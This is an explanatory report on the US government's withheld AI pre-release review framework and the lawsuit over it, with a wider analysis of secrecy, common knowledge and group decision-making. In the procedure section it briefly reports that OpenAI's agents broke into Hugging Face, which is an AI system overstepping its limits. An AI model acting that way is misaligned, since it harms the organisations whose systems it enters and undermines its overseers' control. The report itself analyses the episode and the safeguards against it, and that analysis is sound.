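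Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the group asked the court to order a search by 15 September and the release of records by 30 September. It argued that otherwise each new model would go through the review under rules that outsiders could not examine in time. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Its lawyers also noted that California legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

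The lawsuit also concerned GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate the repair of software flaws. The clearinghouse depends on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, and these were due to expire on 30 September. A senior official had said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Congress therefore had to decide whether to extend the protections without seeing the terms on which companies took part.

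By mid-September the science office had released 132 pages. Protect Democracy gave them to Marcus (2026), who reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost everything was blacked out. Unsurprisingly, the pages showed that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that the group would keep pressing the administration to produce the framework, and called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

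On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the cyber director's office, replying for all four agencies, withheld every page it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, adding that it came despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

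The office supplied an index describing the 30 records, which total 60 pages.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | Exemptions 1 (classified information), 3 (secrecy under another law) and 5 (internal advice and other privileges) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Exemption 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 (confidential business information) |

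The index shows that the framework is only seven pages long and that the government was already approving trusted partners five weeks before the framework's date. It also shows that the only record the government offered on its legal authority was a draft order that predates the one Trump signed. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, yet the official had called the framework unclassified in August. The official may have been wrong, or the text may contain a classified passage. The government may also have classified the framework later, which Executive Order 13526 permits even after someone has requested a document, provided a senior official directs the decision. If the entire text was already classified on 4 August, officials should have discussed it only with company staff who had clearances.

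The government's other grounds for withholding the framework also have weaknesses. For Exemption 3, it relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government, but rules written by officials do not obviously qualify. Exemption 5 protects advice given before a decision, but the framework was a finished policy. The government also claims Exemption 5's protection for presidential communications. That may fit better, though officials had shared the framework's contents with companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these questions as of 6 November.

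In mid-November, members of the president's AI task force discussed voluntary testing under the June order at a closed White House meeting, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. There appears to be no public report that the government had released the framework by early December.

The White House has been more open about its separate voluntary accord with six AI companies. The accord is public and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), fits on one page. CNA reported that the companies agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet those dates but have no equivalent way to check the government's own reviews.

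### Which parts need to be secret?

A review of this kind has at least six parts, and the order does not treat them all alike.

| Part | Status under the June order | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Classified | They measure advanced cyber abilities |
| Threshold | Set through the classified process | The NSA director decides |
| Definitions | Not labelled classified, apart from the threshold | Closed-source, state-of-the-art, a national security risk, according to people briefed |
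| Procedure | Not labelled classified | Up to 30 days' access, in a secure environment according to people briefed |
| Partner criteria | Not labelled classified | The purpose of early access, but not how to qualify |
| Results | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No general rule for publishing them |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions, since publishing live ones would help both developers who wanted to game the test and attackers looking for unrepaired flaws. The choice of questions might also show a rival which methods of attack the NSA knows. The best argument for publication is that a badly designed test could miss a dangerous ability and nobody outside would notice. Independent experts with clearances could check the current questions, and the NSA could publish old ones once someone had repaired the flaws in them. Most researchers still could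 not check the test while it was in use, but publishing live questions would spoil it.

Publishing the threshold might help developers aim just below it and show a rival state what level of cyber ability worries the NSA. But while it is secret, the law firm Ropes & Gray notes, developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the NSA director applies the same threshold to every company.

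Secrecy may be least effective against the companies with the most experience of the review. Suppose the benchmark runs from 0 to 100 and the government tells each developer its score. If a company's first model scores 55 and is exempt, and its second scores 63 and is covered, the company can infer that the threshold lies between those scores, while a company that has never submitted a model lacks that information.

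The NSA could reassure outsiders without revealing the threshold by writing it in a document and publishing a hash of that document, as Anthropic did for its unrepaired software flaws. When the NSA retired the threshold, it could release the document, and anyone could confirm that the agency had not changed the threshold to suit a particular company. The document would need to include some random text, because otherwise people could compute the hash for every likely threshold and find the match.

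Developers can use precise definitions to evade review. If open models are exempt, for example, a developer could avoid review by releasing its model's weights, which might be more dangerous than selling access to the model. But the companies at the August meeting, including several of those best placed to exploit the exemption, already know about it. Those who don't know include legislators who might want to close the loophole.

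The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the order could leave models out if officials defined "covered" narrowly. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced open models from China. If the definition is vague, publishing it would embarrass its drafters more than it would help an attacker. Congress can debate Hoefer's judgement only if it knows what the framework covers.

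Some procedural details, such as where the government keeps a submitted model and who has the passwords, could help a thief. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems could become a target if they held sensitive information about models. Companies might also be more willing to take part if they trusted officials to keep the security arrangements confidential.

The government could publish who runs a review, how long it takes and how a company can challenge its findings without teaching outsiders how to break in. The order leaves open what happens if reviewers find a serious danger on the 29th day. A published procedure could cover that case and help independent evaluators avoid duplicating the government's work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI and two outside organisations published detailed accounts of what had gone wrong. Protect Democracy argues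 that people working to prevent a repeat cannot tell whether the government tests for this kind of failure.

The agencies involved do publish some advice about secure procedures. On 16 October the NSA, CISA and the standards body NIST released ten recommended practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. These include strict limits on network access, ways to shut down agents quickly and drills for staff. If officials can publish this advice, they can probably publish an outline of a model review.

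There is a stronger case for withholding the names of partners than the criteria for choosing them. A thief seeking an unreleased model could use a list of names to find the partner with the weakest security. The government also says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies gave it for national security purposes. This reason is partly commercial, and some companies have disclosed partners themselves, as Anthropic did when it named the launch partners of Project Glasswing.

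A criterion such as "operates a power grid and can keep a model secure" would not tell a thief which companies to target. Without published criteria, a rural hospital does not know whether it can apply, and voters cannot tell whether officials chose a company for its importance or its political connections. The administration could publish the criteria and the number of partners in each industry while withholding the names. Where an industry had only one or two partners, the administration could combine it with another industry in the count.

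Publishing detailed test results could show an attacker which model to steal or which defence they can defeat. It might also expose weaknesses in the government systems used for the test, as a full account of the Mythos test in June could have done. But the public has an interest in knowing whether the government examined a model now on sale and whether it found serious dangers. The developer's safety report is a poor substitute, because the developer wants to sell the model.

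Three days after the June order, Trump issued a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA may therefore have its own interest in using the abilities it has to judge. This supports Trahan's case for a civilian reviewer and gives the public another reason to want at least a summary of each review, though it does not show that the NSA would approve a dangerous model. The summary could give the date of the review, its general conclusion and any conditions the developer accepted, and technical details could follow after repairs.

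Officials could defend withholding all seven pages by arguing that an adversary might combine several harmless details into something useful, but they would need to identify which details are dangerous in combination. They could also argue that private terms are easier to revise as models change. That has little to do with hazard, since officials can revise a published document too. The government told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate a releasable part from any of the 60 pages. This is hard to accept for the framework, because Axios has reported that it does not restrict open models after their release, and disclosing that provision seems unlikely to help an attacker.

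### Does secrecy favour large companies?

The coalition that wrote to the White House argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest AI companies while everyone else works without knowing the rules. Testing that claim requires separating the effects of the review from the effects of keeping its rules secret.

The review itself may slow the leading developers most. A company that releases a model every three months would lose a third of that time if it waited 30 days for the government, unless it could do other work on the model during the review. In June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) warned that US developers could face delays that their Chinese rivals would not. The companies under government pressure that month were Anthropic and OpenAI, both leading developers. Nolan reported that exempting open models could help companies trying to catch up, though others feared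 that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. These effects would mostly remain even if the White House published the framework.

Secrecy gives large companies a different advantage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could comment on the draft, while smaller and open-source developers were generally absent from the August preview, according to Semafor's reporting as Stan recounts it. A start-up with four months of money left and a powerful closed model almost finished would spend a quarter of that money during a 30-day wait, before it could sell anything. A large company can plan for the delay because it knows the rules and can afford to wait. The start-up could ask the government whether its model is covered, but without knowing what officials would require.

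The same problem affects companies that build products on other developers' models. A software company on the trusted-partner list can adapt its product before its competitors have seen the new model. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), from the founder of a company that makes AI software for lawyers, and *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026), from an investor in start-ups, supported Protect Democracy's motion. The group's lawyers argue that such businesses are making irreversible commitments under rules they cannot see. Both witnesses have a commercial interest in disclosure, and large developers may have one in secrecy.

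There is little direct evidence of harm so far. No public figures show that smaller developers have delayed releases or lost customers because they could not read the framework. There is also no public evidence that the large companies asked the White House to keep it secret. The 28 withheld messages could show how many developers had nominated partners and how quickly officials approved them. The claim of an advantage is plausible but unproven, and the secrecy makes it harder to test.

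Secrecy could also undermine the review. People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer their models because they know too little about the process. If one of those companies builds a model that is unusually good at cyberattacks, the government might not examine it until after release. Publishing the definitions, procedure and partner criteria would reduce that risk and remove much of the large companies' advantage. Companies that have already had several models reviewed would still have a better idea of the secret threshold.

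## What restricted discussion does to shared understanding

The critics of the unpublished framework speak mostly for people who lack information. Restricted discussion can also do damage when everyone involved has the information but no one knows that the others have it.

### Private knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is private knowledge when someone knows it but cannot tell who else does. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. The difference matters whenever people will act only if they expect others to act too.

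Suppose an AI company discovers that its new model can break into control software used in power stations, hospitals and banks. It briefs the energy, health and banking regulators separately and asks each to keep the matter confidential. The software's maker will rebuild the product only if all three regulators demand it. Making the demand costs a regulator's industry $10 million in disruption, and a successful joint demand saves each industry $30 million.

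A regulator therefore gains $20 million for its industry if it acts and the other two do too, and loses $10 million if it acts and they don't. If q is the probability that both of the others will act, a regulator should act when 20q is more than 10(1 − q), which means q is above one third. Each regulator knows of the danger but guesses that there is only a 50% chance that the company has briefed any one of the others. The chance that it has briefed both is then 25%, so q is at most 25%. All three regulators wait, and their industries miss a combined gain of $60 million.

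Telling each regulator in private that the other two have had the same briefing may not help. The health regulator would then know that the others know, but it may expect them to still be using their old figure of 25% and therefore to wait, in which case it should wait too. The other two can reason the same way. At a joint meeting, each regulator would see the others hear the news, and they could immediately agree to act together. The meeting would add little risk of a leak, because all three already know the secret.

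Common knowledge does not require much detail. In this case, a short notice to all three regulators, naming everyone who received it, would be enough. Similarly, at the Senate's first AI Insight Forum, by Chuck Schumer's account, every guest raised a hand in favour of a government role, so each could see that the others agreed. Twenty-two private interviews might have produced the same answers without any guest learning what the others had said.

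Private briefings are enough when each recipient can act alone, for instance by installing a repair. Sometimes common knowledge is itself the danger. For example, depositors who privately doubt a bank may leave their money there until an announcement shows them how many others share their doubts.

### When a group misses what one member knows

People may not combine what they know when they meet. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, showed this with students at Miami University in Ohio, who read about three invented candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to choose the best. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. Candidates B and C each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad, so A was the best choice given all the facts.

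In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of A's eight good points, with a different pair for each member. These groups could still have pieced together A's full profile if each member had mentioned the two good points they had read. The researchers had warned all the students that other members might have information they lacked.

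Of the 18 groups whose members had all the facts, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups whose members each had some of the facts. Discussion did not correct the mistake in the groups whose partial facts favoured B, where the share of students preferring B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, because members can identify the best choice only by combining their separate facts.

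Stasser and Titus offered two explanations. The first is that a fact known to more people has more chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one member of a four-person group comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7^4). The second is that people argue for the candidate they already prefer and leave out facts that count against that choice.

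A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full facts, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, give two correlations from the same analysis. Decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how much of their unique information members pooled, and at 0.25 with how far the discussion concentrated on unique information. These two measures statistically account for about 31% and 6% of the variation in decision quality (the squares of the correlations). Mentioning a fact at all seems to matter more than spending a lot of the discussion on it.

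These experiments are a poor guide to how often officials make the wrong decision. The researchers arranged the facts to mislead, and the students' choices had few consequences. When the facts everyone knows point to the right answer, a group loses little by repeating them. But the students could say anything they knew, while an intelligence officer at a meeting on AI may know something that others in the room are not cleared to hear.

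The results favour inviting people who know different things over inviting more people. When experimenters increased groups from three members to eight, members typically talked for longer and spent a larger share of the discussion on information everyone already had. The larger groups did not necessarily bring out more information that only one member had, or make better decisions. At a meeting about the flaw in hospital scheduling software, a second executive from the AI developer would probably repeat the first, but a hospital engineer who knows that installing the repair means postponing operations could change the decision.

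Disagreement at the start can help as well. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) found that groups whose members initially disagreed made better decisions, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively. A single minority view helped as much as complete disagreement. But in Stasser and Titus's study, splitting students' initial support between two inferior candidates did not lead more groups to choose A, the best candidate. All seven groups that chose A when the facts were divided among members happened to include at least two people who favoured A from the start. Seven groups are too few to show whether one dissenter is enough, but a dissenter is more useful if they have reasons to prefer the right option.

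Inviting the same people repeatedly limits leaks and may also help a group pool its facts. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve in *Group composition and decision making*. When members held different clues, the groups most likely to identify the culprit were made up of either acquaintances or two acquaintances and a stranger. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best. A regular panel with one new specialist might therefore do better than a roundtable of people who have never met.

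How a chair runs the meeting also matters. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40% of groups solved the problem when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they began with preferences. They also report that telling members who knows what has improved both discussion and decisions. But by one estimate they cite, almost half of all groups would still choose wrongly after exchanging every fact, because people judge new facts in light of what they already prefer.

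Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested whether a language model could do some of a chair's work. In their experiment, 138 groups of three people chose among candidates for a university post by text chat. In two thirds of the groups, a model followed the conversation, summarised it, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when members agreed too quickly. It did not know which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with the model and 32.6% of groups without it. The comparison groups had no facilitator, so a competent human chair might have done as well. A human chair could also work in a secure room where an outside company's software would be unwelcome.

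### What the 9/11 Commission found

Córdova and colleagues motivate their experiment with a case in which different agencies held separate pieces of the answer. In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications associated with men named Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, and officials suspected that two of them belonged to a terrorist group. The NSA could have found Nawaf's surname, al Hazmi, in its own database, but it saw its job as answering requests, and nobody asked it for the name. The State Department had a record showing that Hazmi held a US visa.

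The CIA learned in January 2000 that the other man, Khalid al Mihdhar, also had a US visa, and did not tell the FBI. Both men landed in Los Angeles on 15 January and later took part in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of its report, lists ten missed opportunities of this kind between January 2000 and August 2001.

Deliberate restriction explains some of what went wrong. Documents about al Qaeda reached the military's Joint Staff in a red ziplock package, and many generals and admirals never had the clearances to read them. The 9/11 Commission also blamed the "need to know" principle more generally, because the principle assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. For example, an NSA analyst who had only part of a name could not have known that a visa clerk had the rest.

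Other failures had more ordinary causes. Officials misunderstood the law, were overworked, or did not notice that a message mattered, and no single manager was responsible for following the two men. The Commission thought it unlikely that putting them on a watchlist would by itself have prevented the attacks. Its findings are strong evidence that the government lost chances to act because agencies did not combine what they knew, but much weaker evidence that fewer restrictions would have stopped the hijackers.

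### Overclassification and the leak of 2010

The Commission attributed officials' habit of withholding information to their incentives. An official risks prosecution or discipline for sharing too much, but suffers none of the harm that results from classifying too much. Even an official who wants the best for the public will tend to choose the higher classification when in doubt.

Senior officials have since said that this still happens. In 2022, Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two senators that faults in the classification system were damaging national security by "impeding our ability to share information in a timely manner" with intelligence partners, oversight bodies and the public. She added that this "erodes the basic trust that our citizens have in their government", according to Defense One's *US Spy Chief Warns Government Is Classifying Too Much Data*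 (2022). In May of that year, she told a Senate committee that "overclassification is a national security problem", as Nextgov's *U.S. Spy Chief Reiterates ‘Overclassification’ Concerns* (2022) reports.

The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president on releasing government secrets, agreed with Haines in *The PIDB Responds to the Director of National Intelligence’s Concerns About Over-Classification* (2022) that far too much information is classified unnecessarily or at too high a level. Her view carries particular weight because she led the agencies she was criticising. But she and the board did not measure over-classification, so their judgements can't be used to calculate what fraction of secrets the government could safely release.

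Defenders of tighter access can point to the leak that followed wider sharing of US diplomatic cables. The State Department had made the cables available on a classified network used by the military, partly in response to calls after 2001 for more sharing. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in November 2010. After the leak became public, the department cut that network off from its database, so people who had used the cables properly also lost access.

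Even very trustworthy people become a serious risk when enough of them have access to a secret. If 500,000 people can read a database and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of leaking it, the chance of a leak in any year is about 39%. Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, called the consequences of the leaked diplomatic cables for US foreign policy fairly modest. A recipe for a virus, leaked in the same way, might have severe consequences.

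The leak supports limits on copying more than limits on wide sharing. The 9/11 Commission had proposed that each report begin with the information in its "most shareable, but still meaningful, form", separate from how the agency obtained it. Readers who needed more could ask for it, and the network would grant or refuse each request and keep a record. An analyst could then find out that a relevant cable existed without being able to copy all 250,000. In AI policy, a shared government database might similarly contain warnings about dangerous models but not the working instructions or the weights.

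### What outsiders lose

Experts outside a closed meeting cannot correct what people say inside it, as with Sam Altman's private claim about a Chinese AGI project. Even careful analysis can be wrong. Anyone can look up the corrected figures for Ellen Meade's study of the Federal Reserve, but an official who had heard the original figures in a private briefing might have kept using them. These cases show how errors can survive, but there appears to be no study comparing the accuracy of closed and public briefings on AI.

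A small number of companies also supply much of what officials hear, and their current and former leaders made up more than half of the guests at the first Insight Forum. Nobody seems to have measured how much of legislators' knowledge of AI comes from developers, but the hidden-profile experiments suggest why the companies' influence may be greater than the guest list implies. If every official in a meeting has had the same company briefing, they are most likely to discuss its contents and least likely to hear a point known only to one official's adviser.

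Legislators who rely on secret evidence may be unable to explain their votes. The clearest example comes from outside AI. In October 2002, before Congress voted to authorise war in Iraq, US intelligence agencies gave members a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and published a shorter version. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the published version had misrepresented the agencies' judgements by leaving out caveats. Bob Graham, who chaired the committee at the time of the vote, had seen the classified version and voted against the war, but he could not tell voters about the doubts it contained. No major AI law has yet depended on secret evidence in this way, though Roger Wicker showed the same restraint when he refused to discuss a classified defence briefing.

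People may also disbelieve a true warning if they cannot check it. For example, a hospital manager might think there is a 10% chance that AI has made her encryption unsafe. If she believes officials would issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, a warning should raise her estimate to 50%. If she suspects they would issue one 60% of the time when the danger wasn't real, perhaps to win a larger budget, the same warning should raise it only to about 14%. Evidence that she or an expert she trusts could examine would bring her estimate closer to 50%.

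There is little evidence that people react this way to AI warnings. Haines asserted that excessive secrecy erodes trust, and the cryptography warning of December 2026 caused confusion. But large technology companies publicly supported that warning, perhaps because they have their own cryptographers or received briefings. There appears to be no survey of whether smaller organisations believed it.

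### What each remedy restores

| Remedy | What it restores | What it does not restore |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Common knowledge of the main conclusion | The ability to check that conclusion |
| Independent reviewers with clearances | Correction of errors | Voters' own access to the evidence |
| Mixed attendance | Facts that only one agency or profession holds | Anything for people outside the room |
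| Expiry date | Access once the danger has passed | Access while the decision is still open |
| Later publication of records | Accountability for what people said | The chance to influence the outcome |

A public summary is the quickest remedy and often needs the fewest resources. One sentence naming the organisations that had been briefed would have let the three regulators act together. A summary can mislead when its writers leave out doubts, as happened with the Iraq estimate. Someone outside the agency that wrote both versions could read them and state publicly whether the summary reflects the original's confidence and any dissent. Writing the shareable version first, as the 9/11 Commission recommended, also makes it harder to treat publication as an afterthought.

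Independent reviewers can find mistakes without exposing the secret to many more people. Suppose one reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing a serious error in a classified test of an AI model. If three reviewers work separately, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94%. Adding three people to a small group would raise the risk of a leak only slightly. The benefit shrinks if the reviewers share the same training or assumptions. The agency under review should not be able to choose the reviewers by itself or withdraw their clearances because it dislikes their conclusions. If reviewers may publish at least a verdict, they can reassure people who will never see the test, though those people still have to trust the reviewers.

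Mixed attendance is the remedy with the most experimental support, provided that the chair brings out what each person knows. However, a company may speak less frankly in front of a regulator or a rival. A mixed meeting can still be small. The 9/11 Commission wanted information to move widely among analysts, but it recommended intelligence committees of perhaps seven or nine members in each chamber of Congress. It expected members of a small committee to feel more responsible for its work, and they would serve without fixed terms so that they could build up expertise. The committees would then report problems to all the other legislators, who would otherwise be no better informed.

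If a secret has an expiry date, an official who wants to keep it has to act, instead of somebody having to learn that it exists and argue for its release. Navaie's public log of restrictions would apply this idea to research. A date that only prompts a review may achieve little because, as Defense One notes, the work of reviewing secrets for release grows with the amount of data. Automatic release would suit a retired test threshold or the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and a named official could still renew the restriction by giving a reason. Automatic release would be reckless for a virus design, which should stay secret until someone has checked that releasing it is safe.

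Publishing records later lets outsiders learn from decisions they can no longer change. In 2004, for example, the 9/11 Commission made public what the NSA had known in late 1999. But expecting publication does not reliably improve the discussion itself. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment in which making groups accountable to an outside audience improved neither their information sharing nor their decisions, and the Federal Reserve's newer members asked fewer questions once they expected their words to be published. A full transcript may have to wait for years, but a list of closed briefings, with their dates, broad subjects and speakers, could appear within weeks. A legislator who had missed a briefing could then ask for it.
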